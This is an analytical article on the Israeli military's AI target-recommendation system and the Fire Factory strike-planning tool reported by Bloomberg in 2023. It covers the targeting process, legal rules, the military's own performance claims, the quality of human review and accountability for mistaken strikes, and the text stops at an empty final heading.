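# Bloomberg's 2023 report on the Israeli military's Fire Factory and AI target selection

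## How the Israeli military used AI for targeting before July 2023

On July 16, 2023, Bloomberg published a report by Marissa Newman on two AI tools that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used for air strikes. One searches large amounts of data and recommends targets. The other, Fire Factory, turns approved targets into a plan for a raid. IDF officials confirmed that both were in use, and the news drew attention because no international or national rules governed the technology, according to Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* and TechSpot, whose summaries this paragraph uses in place of Bloomberg's own text.

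Both tools are decision-support systems, which give a commander or analyst information or proposals but do not themselves release weapons. According to *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025), militaries can use such software to clean raw sensor data, search it for usable intelligence, fill in the details of a target, and plan the strike.

### From a target to a strike

What militaries call the targeting cycle runs from choosing aims, through developing targets and matching weapons to them, to the strike and an assessment of its results. Michael Schmitt and John Merriam, two American military lawyers who visited Israel at the IDF's invitation, describe the Israeli version in detail in *The Tyranny of Context* (2015). They sort the air force's procedure into four categories of their own: target development, target assessment, pre-strike controls and strike operations. The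 IDF counts ten steps and was reluctant to reveal exactly how it makes its decisions.

In target development, planners decide what to attack. They start with the effect they want, such as whether a strike must destroy the target or only degrade it, or whether a road must be unusable permanently or for a limited time. They assess how certain the intelligence is about place and time and what gaps remain. They also consider whether to strike by day or night, when in the campaign the strike must happen, and whether a second attack could make up for a failed first one. Targets that pass this process go into the target bank, the IDF's master list of targets prepared for possible attack. Military lawyers review each proposed target to check that it is a military objective and to look for likely civilian harm, Merriam wrote in Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023).

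Someone then has to match a weapon to the target, which Merriam calls by its professional term, "weaponeering". This means adjusting the size of the munition, the angle of attack and other factors so that the strike achieves its military purpose with less damage to the surroundings. Because an entry in the target bank may be months old, staff also check shortly before an attack that the object is still there and that no civilians have moved into the line of fire, according to The Jerusalem Post.

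Some targets do not pass through the bank. Ground forces mostly fire at targets that appear suddenly, such as a rocket crew setting up, which the IDF calls time-critical. Small "attack cells" handle these, and the officer in charge of a cell decides whether to strike under rules that commanders and lawyers set in advance. Schmitt and Merriam point out that the cell has no lawyer of its own, while an American one always does.

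Finding a target and planning a strike on it are different problems. Finding a target means judging evidence, such as whether intercepted calls and drone footage show that a house is a rocket store, and a mistake puts the wrong building or person on the target list. Planning takes that list as given and is more like scheduling, since it divides the targets among the available aircraft and hours. According to The New Arab, Fire Factory works from data on targets that the military has already approved, so its plans can be no better than the list. Planning still matters a great deal to people nearby, because the choice of bomb and hour affects how many of them a strike will harm.

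### Three rules from the law of war

The arguments about these tools depend on three legal rules, which *Israeli Targeting* (Merriam and Schmitt, 2015) explains for non-lawyers.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on even a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take beforehand. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose targets, weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm when this doesn't reduce the military advantage, and warn civilians when circumstances permit.

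The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined it but accepts many of its targeting provisions, including the core of these three rules, as customary law that binds every state.

The IDF accepts that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but it judges how much doubt is too much by what is reasonable given the target's value and the time available to learn more. There is therefore no fixed legal threshold for the confidence score a system attaches to a target. Merriam and Schmitt stress that proportionality compares unlike things and cannot be reduced to mathematics. A program might estimate how many people are in a building, but a commander must still judge whether that number is excessive.

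Merriam and Schmitt thought Israel's legal positions were broadly defensible, though they disagreed with some. They relied heavily on interviews with IDF officers and did not set out to judge whether any particular strike was lawful.

### Running out of targets

In its earlier Gaza campaigns, the IDF ran short of targets because it used up the target bank it had built in peacetime. Former military lawyers told Schmitt and Merriam that in some conflicts, forces went through most of the preplanned targets in the early days and then turned almost entirely to targets that emerged during the fighting. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, says the air force had struck every target it knew of within a few weeks. Hamas and Islamic Jihad also moved people and weapons out of their hiding places once a war began, which left part of the bank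 out of date.

Aviv Kochavi, who became chief of staff in 2019, made the shortage a priority. As head of military intelligence around 2010, he had introduced data mining to look for things analysts would otherwise miss. He ordered the creation of a General Staff Targeting Directorate to act as the focal point for all the units that acquire targets. Military intelligence opened a Targeting Center at its Gelilot base as part of the new directorate. Israel National News reported that the aims were an efficient process and a higher rate of target acquisition on all fronts, with Gaza first. The directorate would also be the first to apply military intelligence's data science and machine learning to targeting. According to RUSI, the directorate's data includes drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and records of how individuals and large groups move and behave.

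A second reform that year concerned the networks that carry such data. The air force, navy and ground forces had each run their own, and much of the data from border sensors was either not stored or not combined with other sources. As Colonel Eli Birenbaum described in Defense News' *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of 'artificial intelligence war'*, Kochavi set up a digital transformation division under the multiyear Momentum plan to hold every new project to common standards. Birenbaum thought that combining data and AI could raise the IDF's lethality by a factor of 10 to 100, though this was a hope rather than a measured result. The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer* reported in 2021 that the plan also called for AI to enlarge the target bank significantly, so faster targeting was announced policy well before Bloomberg's report.

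### The "first AI war"

The new arrangements had their first large test in Operation Guardian of the Walls, the fighting with Hamas in Gaza from May 10 to 21, 2021. The IDF attacked more than 1,500 targets in those twelve days, according to *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?* (Antebi, 2022). Within days of the ceasefire, The Jerusalem Post published *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*. In a passage that the technology site Slashdot reprinted, a senior intelligence officer told the paper that AI had for the first time been "a key component and power multiplier" in fighting the enemy. The article named three programs from Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit: the Alchemist, the Gospel and the Depth of Wisdom.

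At least one of the systems, the Gospel, predated the war. It won an innovation award in 2020, according to posts on the military's website cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Sylvia also dates Fire Factory's first use in combat to the 2021 operation.

The slogan "first AI war" is not very informative. Antebi, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies and a reserve major in the air force, treats it as a nickname for an operation that combined air defense, standoff weapons and many intelligence systems. In September 2025, a former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that the first AI war was instead the one Israel was then fighting. The 2021 publicity does show that the IDF was content for the world to know it used AI to find targets.

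### The military's own numbers

In November 2022, Kochavi told an intelligence conference that the Targeting Center had connected existing sensors to AI and now produced as many targets in "a month or two" as the IDF had once identified in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'*.

The fullest account came in April 2023, when the Jerusalem Post visited the target bank's headquarters. Before 2019, the unit found and approved about 10 targets in 10 days; by the time of the visit, it could do around 100 in the same period. The time needed to link a new target to enemy activity had fallen from 24 hours to three minutes. The bank of targets in Lebanon had grown from hundreds to thousands. The paper reported that in a new conflict, the IDF could double the number of targets in the bank during the fighting instead of running out.

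Besides AI, the paper credited a large increase in drones and satellites and a change in personnel. About 200 trained targeting soldiers now worked at one site, whereas their predecessors had been scattered across many. Under the old system, the air force might write down a target by hand during a phone call and then type it into its own computers. The paper argued that the technology would have fallen far short of its potential without the change in personnel. That makes it hard to say how much of the tenfold increase came from the software.

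The three-minute figure seems to cover only the step in which the software pulls the relevant data together for an analyst, with people doing the rest of the work. If all 200 soldiers did nothing but develop new targets, 100 targets in 10 days would come to about 20 days of one person's work per target. They surely had other duties, such as keeping old entries current, but each target probably still took far longer than three minutes.

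The unit had once reserved its deepest searches for senior commanders. Greater capacity let it also pursue low-ranking fighters, even on a lead as slight as a partly hidden green and orange wall. The paper acknowledged that this could cause more errors or lower standards. It reported that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever, but gave no error rate to support this.

### What a published study added in June 2023

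A month before the Bloomberg report, the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg published *Embracing the Organized Mess*, Dolinko and Antebi's survey of Israeli military AI. It names the same three programs: the Alchemist, which detects targets visually in real time; the Gospel, which generates target recommendations; and the Depth of Wisdom, which remains classified. It also reports that the IDF produced 200 "high-quality" targets in the twelve days of the 2021 operation, a number that had previously taken almost a year, and that the air force attacked half of them.

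| Account | Earlier pace | Later pace | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, in JNS | a year's targets in a year | the same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
| The Jerusalem Post | 10 targets in 10 days | about 100 in 10 days | about 10 times |
| Dolinko and Antebi | 200 high-quality targets in almost a year | 200 in 12 days of fighting | nearly 30 times |

The first two rows agree well, and a wartime push might explain the third. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because Kochavi and the target bank's staff spoke for the IDF, and Dolinko and Antebi relied largely on Israeli press reports about a secretive organization. The 200 targets also don't account for most of the bombing in 2021. The air force struck about a hundred of them, fewer than one in fifteen of the more than 1,500 targets the IDF attacked.

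In their pages on command and control, Dolinko and Antebi describe systems that rank hundreds or thousands of targets and examine which armaments and people could act against each one, a job they call slow or even impossible for humans. One system, from the IDF's Computer and IT Directorate, helps plan attacks and coordinate the different units. They don't name any of these systems, so it is unclear from their text whether Fire Factory was among them, but the functions are similar to Fire Factory's.

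Much of what Bloomberg described about both planning and target-finding was therefore already public in outline. In a Ynet interview dated June 30, 2023, quoted in The Jewish Press (2024), Kochavi called AI probably the most radical of the technological revolutions, "for better or worse", and gave the Targeting Directorate as an example of its use.

Dolinko and Antebi admire the Israeli effort but see a weakness in its data. The defense establishment gathers data mostly in routine times, and combat changes the patterns, so a model may fit past conditions better than the war it is used in. They found no single Israeli body in charge of overseeing military AI as of May 2023. The IDF had not made public any position on whether its systems could explain their outputs, on bias, or on how AI affects the pace of war.

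## What Bloomberg reported about the two systems

Dolinko and Antebi had described Israeli attack-planning software without naming it. Bloomberg named one such program, Fire Factory, and quoted an officer on how much time the military's AI was saving. DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* (2023) identifies the officer as Colonel Uri, head of the army's digital transformation unit. That unit probably grew out of Kochavi's network reform, in which case Uri's job was to build systems, not pick targets.

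IDF officials confirmed both tools but disclosed little about their use. Bloomberg's report mentioned no specific operations, according to The Defense Post's *Israel Military Using New AI System in Combat Operations*. Ynetnews reports that the IDF does not comment on private defense contracts. None of the summaries identifies the company or unit that wrote Fire Factory.

The summaries differ on Iran. Ynetnews wrote that officials had confirmed using AI to advance logistical preparations for a strike on Iran. Thubron wrote in *Israeli defense forces employ more AI weapons systems in reinvention of warfare* that Israel would use the tools in a larger war if tensions over Iran's nuclear program kept rising. Thubron's version fits better with Bloomberg's report, which named no operations, though Ynetnews's "preparations" might just mean contingency planning.

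DailyAI also quoted Antebi, who assumed that the United States, China and perhaps others had advanced systems of this kind. But as far as Antebi knew, those countries had never demonstrated operational use and success.

### The target-recommendation system

The summaries contain much less detail about the first tool than about the second. It takes in a very large amount of data and recommends targets for air strikes. The summaries omit its name, the type of model, how strong the evidence must be before it recommends a target, and whether it proposes buildings, people or both. The Gospel is an obvious candidate because the IDF had already spoken of it publicly, but none of the July 2023 summaries links the two.

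The system presumably draws on some of the drone footage, intercepts and other data that the Targeting Directorate holds. Ynetnews reports that the IDF also processes aerial and satellite photos, but doesn't say which data the system uses.

Human approval comes after the recommendation. In a passage that The Jerusalem Post quoted, Bloomberg cited an IDF official as saying that human operators "vet and approve individual targets and air raid plans". This describes two decisions, first whether to accept a proposed target and later whether to accept the plan that Fire Factory has built from the accepted targets. The summaries do not cover how long the first decision takes, what reviewers see, or how often they reject a target.

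### Fire Factory's four functions

Fire Factory calculates munition loads, prioritizes targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. Inquirer Technology's *Israel uses AI to facilitate military operations* (2023) took this list from the Hindustan Times. Other outlets give it in almost the same words, so they probably all drew on one sentence in the Bloomberg report.

The *munition load* is what each aircraft must carry for its targets, so calculating it is part of weaponeering. The 2023 summaries mention only the size of the load. In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, a paper for a Lithuanian military staff course, Maksimovičiūtė says that Fire Factory also selects the type of ammunition and can assign targets to artillery. The paper relies on other authors' books for this, so it is weak evidence that the software does more than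 Bloomberg reported.

A target's *priority* determines how soon the force strikes it and, if there are too few aircraft, whether the force leaves it for later. *Assignment* pairs each target with a particular aircraft or drone. Thubron and Ynetnews both write of thousands of targets at this step. Fire Factory only proposes the *schedule*, which sets the time of each strike.

Uri said that work which used to take hours now took minutes, with "a few more minutes for human review", and that the same number of people could do much more. The quotation doesn't specify the task, but he most likely meant planning, because DailyAI places the quotation right after a description of Fire Factory and The Defense Post describes making action plans in just a few minutes.

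If a plan covered 1,000 targets and the review took five minutes, the reviewer would have 0.3 seconds per target. Uri gave no such figures, and the "thousands" may refer to the software's capacity rather than the size of a typical raid. But a reviewer with a plan close to that size could only judge it as a whole and would have to rely on the earlier approval of each target.

### Assignment and scheduling under limits

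In general terms, this is an assignment and scheduling problem. The planner has a list of targets and a limited number of aircraft, each with a limited payload and range. Some targets need a heavy bomb that only certain aircraft carry. Others are worth striking only before a certain hour, or only after another strike has destroyed a radar. The aim is a plan that respects all these limits and scores as well as possible on some measure.

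The number of possible plans grows very quickly, from 3,628,800 ways to pair ten aircraft one to one with ten targets to more than a trillion with fifteen of each. Mathematicians have had fast methods for one-to-one pairing since the 1950s. The problem is much harder when a target may need several weapons, each weapon may miss, and flights must fit into time windows. Planning software then often produces a good plan rather than the best one. Still, computers have long been much faster than people at this work, so a drop from hours to minutes is believable and is not by itself evidence of an advance in AI.

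Someone has to decide what counts as a good plan. In an invented case, one aircraft has two approved targets and two time slots, one in the afternoon and one at night. One target is in an office building, with 10 civilians nearby in the afternoon and none at night. The other is a workshop under an apartment block, with 5 civilians nearby in the afternoon and 40 at night. Striking the workshop in the afternoon and the office at night puts 5 civilians at risk. The opposite order, with the same targets and bombs, puts 50 at risk.

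Now suppose the more dangerous order saves fuel and flying time, and the program gives those savings 30 points. The program also subtracts λ points for each civilian at risk, so the 45 additional people lower that order's score by 45λ points. If λ is 1, the program chooses the safer order. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is only 22.5 points and it chooses the more dangerous one. The choice switches at λ = 2/3, where the penalty equals the 30 points for fuel and time.

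A reviewer who checked the office and the workshop one at a time would not see λ or the other possible order, and might have approved the workshop assuming an afternoon strike. Someone who reviewed the finished plan would see the order the program chose, but would not know that a safer one existed unless the software displayed it. The rule on precautions applies here because it covers the choice of weapons and tactics as well as targets. Nobody has said publicly whether Fire Factory counts expected civilian harm or who sets its priorities.

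Two products from the Israeli arms company Rafael give some idea of the factors such software uses. Mimran and Dahan write in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* that Rafael's Fire Weaver system chooses which weapon should attack a target based on location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition. They add that it is meant to reduce collateral damage, but they don't list this among the selection criteria. Savage (2023) reported for the defense publication Janes that Rafael also launched a suite called Puzzle at the Paris Air Show in June 2023. Puzzle shows the user dates, times and priorities for identified targets and assigns weapons to them. Rafael was therefore showing foreign buyers software with functions close to Fire Factory's a month before the Bloomberg report.

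No source discloses how Fire Factory reaches its results, so "AI" could mean several things. The system could be an optimization program, which searches for the plan that scores highest under rules people wrote. It could be a model trained on past plans or strikes to imitate what worked or predict what will. It could also combine the two, for example by using a trained model to estimate how much damage a bomb will do and an optimizer to plan with that estimate.

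There are only indirect clues about whether the system uses an optimization program or a model trained on old plans. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer at the Hebrew University and former legal adviser to the army, said in AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow* that some steps in Israel's targeting systems are simple if/then rules and others are more complicated. Uri mentioned "neural networks and the like" to Bloomberg, but he was describing complex AI components in general. The difference would matter to anyone inspecting the system, because a weight in an optimization program, such as λ, is a number that an inspector can read and question. In a trained model, the weight is implicit in the plans officers approved in the past, and there may be no single number to look up.

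### Does Fire Factory find targets or plan strikes?

Accounts of Fire Factory conflict even on its basic purpose, and they differ to a fairly small degree on its data. Ynetnews says that it examines data from previous attacks, while The New Arab says it works on targets the military has already approved. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also writes of data on pre-authorized targets. Both could be true, since a planner needs approved targets to schedule and could use records of earlier strikes to estimate munition loads. One phrase may also have changed as outlets rewrote it. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), which Mimran and Dahan wrote with two colleagues, refers to "historical data about previously authorized strike targets", which is close to both versions.

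The larger disagreement is over whether Fire Factory finds targets. Some articles merge the two tools. The Defense Post describes a single system that both identifies targets and assigns them to aircraft. Dana, in *The future of AI warfare is taking place in Israel without oversight*, says the military designed Fire Factory to select targets. Mada (2023), in *Palestine Becomes Test Field for Israeli Military Artificial Intelligence Technology*, says it processes satellite images, camera footage and intercepted calls to find targets in weeks instead of months. That doesn't match Uri's account, which spoke of hours and minutes, and Mada's English text is a machine translation from Indonesian.

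A legal journal article from winter 2026 still mistakenly says that Fire Factory proposes potential targets for air strikes. Its footnote cites a Fox News story from April 2023, which appeared three months before the Bloomberg report and doesn't mention Fire Factory.

The Jerusalem Post is harder to dismiss because its reporter had visited the target bank. Its analysis of the Bloomberg report treats Fire Factory and the target bank as the same thing and calls the bank's commander, a Colonel S., the Fire Factory commander. But the article the newspaper published in April 2023, after the visit, never uses the name Fire Factory. It describes how analysts find and check targets but doesn't mention munition loads or flight schedules. The Jerusalem Post may have known that the unit used the name more broadly, but it more likely assumed Bloomberg had written about the place its reporter had already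 seen.

The target bank and the planning of raids may also overlap in practice. In March 2026, Hvylya, citing The Economist, reported that Israeli planners had shown American counterparts a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched with munitions. If so, some of the planning happens before anyone orders a raid, and its results are stored in the bank with the intelligence.

Mimran and Dahan place Fire Factory in two phases of the targeting cycle, target development and capabilities analysis, as they had done in the Lieber Institute article. In the American version of the cycle, target development includes setting priorities, and capabilities analysis means working out which weapons would have the desired effect. Their placement therefore covers two of the four functions, priority and munition loads, but not assigning aircraft or setting times, which belong to later phases.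 It also doesn't require Fire Factory to find targets.

The Lieber Institute article makes Fire Factory's role less clear, though, by comparing it to a blend of two US Army programs, Prometheus and FIRESTORM. Prometheus looked for targets in satellite images, and FIRESTORM matched targets to weapons. In a later interview with AFCEA, Mimran said that Fire Factory sorts collected information into categories from which threats or targets might emerge, and that the Gospel then turns these into targets. This puts Fire Factory before any target exists, which is hard to reconcile with Mimran's own written account of a system that uses data on authorized targets.

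Fire Factory probably plans strikes on targets that people have already approved. Its four reported functions all require an existing list of targets, and Bloomberg reported that a different tool recommends targets. Sylvia also describes Fire Factory as a system for planning air strikes, and RSIS places it at the stage of carrying them out. Most of the articles repeat Bloomberg, so they add little independent evidence. Outsiders cannot settle the question because, as Sylvia notes, the IDF has not given them access to its systems.

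The confusion affects how much depends on Uri's "few more minutes" of review. Those minutes might be the only human check before a strike if Fire Factory found targets as well as planning the raid, but if it only plans, each target has already been through a separate approval. Finding targets and planning raids also need different tests, because a planning system can make mistakes even with a perfect target list.

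### Speed without error rates

Uri's statement about speed is the only measure of performance in the summaries of the Bloomberg report. The summaries give no accuracy figure for the recommended targets, no error rate for the raid plans, no test results, and no named strike in which the IDF used either tool.

The IDF could in principle produce such figures. For the recommendation system, it could publish how often reviewers rejected a proposal and how often an accepted one later turned out to be wrong. For Fire Factory, it could give the same target list to the software and to human planners, then compare the munitions and predicted civilian harm in each plan. After a real raid, it could check the predicted damage against the actual damage. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, asked how anyone could know a system's accuracy without having trained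 and tested it on people, according to DailyAI. That objection applies most strongly to software that marks people as targets, since planners could test much of a scheduling program on invented raids.

Israeli officials told The Jerusalem Post that mistakes had dropped radically because of the AI's precision. The paper pointed to more than 20 drone strikes in Jenin earlier that July, which by its account killed 12 Palestinians, all combatants. But it didn't say that the IDF had used either tool in those strikes, and it didn't compare them with similar strikes planned without AI. Twenty strikes is also a small sample for software that supposedly handles thousands of targets.

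By 2026 the military was willing to name a campaign in which it used AI for planning. Calcalist's *From drones to warnings* reports that a senior official told Israeli reporters the IDF was using AI for mission planning and other tasks in Operation Roaring Lion against Iran.

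## The dispute over human approval and accountability

Israeli officials defended the tools by arguing that people still made the decisions and that greater precision meant fewer mistakes and fewer civilian deaths. They had already made this argument to The Jerusalem Post, which noted the same defense in the Bloomberg report. According to Ynetnews, the military had also acknowledged a question about how transparent its algorithms were, but said that soldiers scrutinized the use of AI meticulously and could review how a system had reached a decision.

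DailyAI called the human review of every target and plan "thorough", but that word does not appear in the Bloomberg passage that The Jerusalem Post quoted.

Supporters also argued that algorithms might surpass human abilities and so reduce casualties. This is plausible for planning, because a program can compare far more combinations of bomb and hour than a staff officer can. For finding targets, it depends on whether analysts use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to produce more targets. Colonel Uri's remark that the same number of people now did "much more" suggests that at least some of the time went into producing more targets.

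Approving more targets can cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy. Suppose analysts approved 100 targets and got 10 of them wrong. If software halves the error rate to 5% but lets them approve 1,000 targets, 50 will be wrong. Officials could truthfully say the system was more accurate, even though it led to five times as many mistaken approvals. The IDF reported a roughly tenfold rise in pace, but without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether mistakes rose or fell.

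### The evidence from Jenin

In July 2023, The Jerusalem Post claimed that the drone strikes in Jenin, in the West Bank, had killed 12 Palestinians and "not a single civilian". This was the most specific evidence offered that month, but UN accounts differ from it in several ways.

On July 3, the first day, OCHA (2023), the UN's humanitarian coordination office, reported that Israeli forces had shot dead five Palestinians, including two children. If so, air strikes killed at most seven of the twelve, and the newspaper was wrong to attribute all twelve deaths to the drone campaign. More than 1,000 ground troops took part, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian overview* (2023).

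OCHA's July 6 report, *Israeli forces’ operation in Jenin* (2023), gives the Palestinian Health Ministry's figures of twelve dead, including four children, and 143 injured. In a United Nations (2023) statement, three independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted five children among the dead and said the operation might constitute a war crime.

None of these accounts shows whether any of the children had been fighting. A person under 18 who takes part in hostilities can lose civilian protection from attack, so the children's ages alone don't disprove the newspaper's claim. But the newspaper gave no evidence that all twelve were combatants, and it left out the injured.

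Nobody said the IDF had used the tools in Jenin. Even if it had, and the claim were right, twenty strikes would be too few to test them. If each strike had a 14% chance of hitting the wrong target, there would still be about a 5% chance of twenty strikes without a mistake.

The Jerusalem Post added that civilian deaths in the Gaza fighting of August 2022 and May 2023 were very low compared with earlier conflicts. In most cases where civilians did die, it wrote, intelligence and legal officers had known the risk and accepted it for the military advantage. The newspaper was arguing that these deaths were not AI errors, but its account also limits the officials' argument, because fewer mistakes would not have prevented deaths that officers had foreseen and accepted. Better planning might have prevented some of them by identifying a time when the target's family was out.

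### How long is "a few more minutes"?

Uri did not say whether the "few more minutes for human review" covered a whole plan or each target. The table compares both readings, using five minutes as an illustrative figure.

| Targets in the plan | Five minutes for the whole plan | Five minutes for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 seconds per target | 50 minutes of work |
| 100 | 3 seconds per target | about 8 hours of work |
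| 1,000 | 0.3 seconds per target | about 83 hours of work |

Either meaning is possible for a small raid. For 1,000 targets, a five-minute check of each would take ten reviewers more than eight hours, which doesn't fit Uri's account of work that took minutes. All 200 soldiers at the target bank could finish in 25 minutes, but only if they did nothing else.

Uri probably meant planning, in which case these figures leave out the earlier vetting of each target. The 20-second checks that journalists reported in 2024 were part of a different step, the marking of individual suspects.

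Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can also undermine human review. Mimran and Dahan point out that commanders are free to disregard the Gospel's recommendations, but they think the bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, when commanders must decide quickly and under constant pressure to act. A good record can make the problem worse, because a reviewer who has seen 99 sound proposals in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

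The IDF could measure how well reviewers catch errors by slipping flawed targets into their queues during training, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The share that reviewers caught would be much better evidence of human oversight than the existence of an approval button. None of the accounts of the Bloomberg report mentions such a test.

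Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots worried that the approval step might disappear. DailyAI quotes her as saying that "just a software change" could make a semi-autonomous system completely autonomous. This is partly right for Fire Factory. A crewed aircraft still has a pilot who must accept the mission, and a drone that takes orders from a human operator would need new connections before a planning program could launch its weapons. But once those connections existed, removing the approval step could be a small change, and an outside inspector could not detect it by looking at the aircraft.

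### Traceability and explainability

Bloomberg asked Uri how anyone could police a system too fast and complex for a human brain to follow. Uri answered that it was "pretty complicated" to understand how a neural network reached its output, so he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability." He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process, even if he did not know what each artificial neuron was doing.

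Explainability is the ability to say why a model produced an output, while traceability is the ability to reconstruct the critical steps and data behind it without understanding the model's inner workings.

Suppose a strike kills a family in a house that the target-recommendation system had wrongly proposed as a rocket store. A good trace might show that the system used a three-week-old drone image and an intercepted call linked to the wrong address, and that the reviewer approved the target after 40 seconds without opening the image. An investigator could then establish which data were wrong, who accepted them and what that person could have seen.

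The trace would not show why the model gave so much weight to the call, or whether it would make the same mistake about other houses. An explanation of the model's output could answer the first question and help with the second, so it matters most for preventing a repeat.

The difference is smaller if the military keeps the exact data and model version. Investigators could then rerun the system without the call and see whether it still proposed the house. With Fire Factory, they could change the weight on civilian harm, if the program has one, and compare the plans. Such experiments can show which inputs changed the result, though they don't explain everything inside a neural network.

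Traceability, though, depends on someone deciding beforehand which steps are critical enough to record, and an unexpected failure may happen in a step that nobody thought to log. At least in the passages that other outlets quoted, Uri didn't say what the IDF's systems record or how long the IDF keeps the records.

### Who answers for a wrong strike?

If the AI makes a mistake in its calculation and nobody can explain it, "then who do we blame for the mistake?" Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser to the army, asked Bloomberg. He warned that one error could kill an entire family and, according to DailyAI, argued that the IDF should use AI only for defense. In his view, people cannot rely on AI to make decisions that rest on values.

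The Jerusalem Post considered who could be prosecuted and concluded that there might be nobody. Colonel S. commanded the target bank, but a court could hardly hold an intelligence manager responsible for technical failures beyond their expertise. Uri and other technologists understood the software better, but they worked on building it and might have had nothing to do with the decision to strike. The drone operator pulled the trigger but knew that both the AI and an intelligence officer had approved the target. The newspaper asked whether this was a "convenient" arrangement that made accountability impossible.

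The argument omits the commander who ordered the attack and includes the intelligence officer who approved the target only as part of the drone operator's excuse. Mimran and Dahan start from the commander, who they write has ultimate authority over targeting in the IDF's system. They add that the legal test for an attack is what a reasonable military commander would have done, which cannot apply to a computer. They do not propose criminal liability for designers. Mimran had largely answered the question from 2023, and had also moved from opposing offensive AI to accepting it under strict human approval.

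If the commander is responsible, investigators need to know what information the commander had, what doubts it should have raised and what further checks were feasible, but they may not need to know why the model erred. Traceability can supply much of what they need, so The Jerusalem Post seems too pessimistic in saying that a trace of the data would probably fall far short of a basis for prosecution. For example, a record showing that an officer approved targets without opening the evidence could be damning even if no one understood the neural network well.

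Still, a commander can be responsible for a decision without being guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly and reasonably trusted a wrong recommendation may not have committed one. The same is true of a commander who trusted a lying informant, but AI makes the problem larger because one flaw can affect many targets and because a commander can cite the system's good record as a reason for trusting it. The state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty, but this may not satisfy people who want to see someone tried.

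The remedies can also conflict. Mimran and Dahan want another authority in the chain of command to approve each target separately, with further checks by lawyers and other experts, without exception. This should catch more errors, but it also makes it easier for each person to blame someone else. The Jerusalem Post urged the IDF to work out a format for holding someone accountable for AI errors before one killed civilians, and to seek recognition for it from like-minded countries in Europe and the United States. It didn't say what the format should be. The IDF could name one officer accountable for each approval, however many others have checked the target.

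### Which rules applied

Bloomberg wrote that the technology was not subject to any international or state-level regulation. That is fair if "regulation" means rules written specifically for military AI. Mimran and Dahan found no treaty or customary rule that bans it. But the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to a strike regardless of what software helped to plan it. Ynetnews went further and wrote that there was not even "national oversight", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that military lawyers review proposed targets.

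Ynetnews also wrote that Israel was among only a few countries, including Russia, that had refused to sign an international agreement on military AI. This was almost certainly the Call to Action from REAIM, a military AI summit hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea in The Hague in February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) said the summit was meant to put the responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda. Israel attended but did not sign, and Russia was not invited, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Many other countries did not sign either. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states that agreed to the text, fewer than a third of the UN's members.

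The Call to Action had no legal status, so signing it would not have regulated Fire Factory. Ynetnews reported that Israel still feared the commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies. Liran Antebi's impression was that no other country had demonstrated success with such systems. This may help explain Israel's caution, since a country that believes it is ahead has more to lose from limits. The lack of foreign results for comparison also made the IDF's claims harder to check.

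### Legal review under Article 36

Mimran and Dahan want the IDF to review these tools under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law. Fire Factory is not a weapon, but they argue that "means of warfare" includes systems that facilitate military operations. On that reading, the duty covers both Fire Factory and the Gospel.

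Mimran and Dahan divide the legal review into three stages. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule prohibits the tool, then whether its use might violate general prohibitions, such as those protecting the environment. Finally, reviewers consider the Martens Clause, which appeals to "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience where specific rules are lacking. Mimran and Dahan think Fire Factory and the Gospel do not directly violate any prohibition, because the tools only support decisions.

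That answer makes the review look easy to pass. A more demanding review could examine whether Fire Factory counts civilian harm, whether it shows reviewers a safer alternative, and how many targets a person can check properly in an hour. These questions concern how people use the software, which creates most of the legal risk.

Israel has not joined the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 binds all states as customary law. Mimran and Dahan add that the UN Human Rights Committee derives a similar duty of review from the right to life. The disagreement may matter less in practice. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Israel calls legal review the best available way to keep weapons lawful and conducts reviews much like those under Article 36. None of the accounts of Fire Factory says whether it went through a legal review.

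The Lieber Institute article also examines Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. Their makers leave the decision to attack to an operator, who can watch live video and call off the strike. According to the article, the designs offer few safeguards that work independently of the operator during jamming or very fast fighting. Fire Factory is a different kind of product, but relying on its reviewers has the same weakness. In addition, a person who approves a plan in advance may not see the target at the moment of attack.

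### International rules in late 2026

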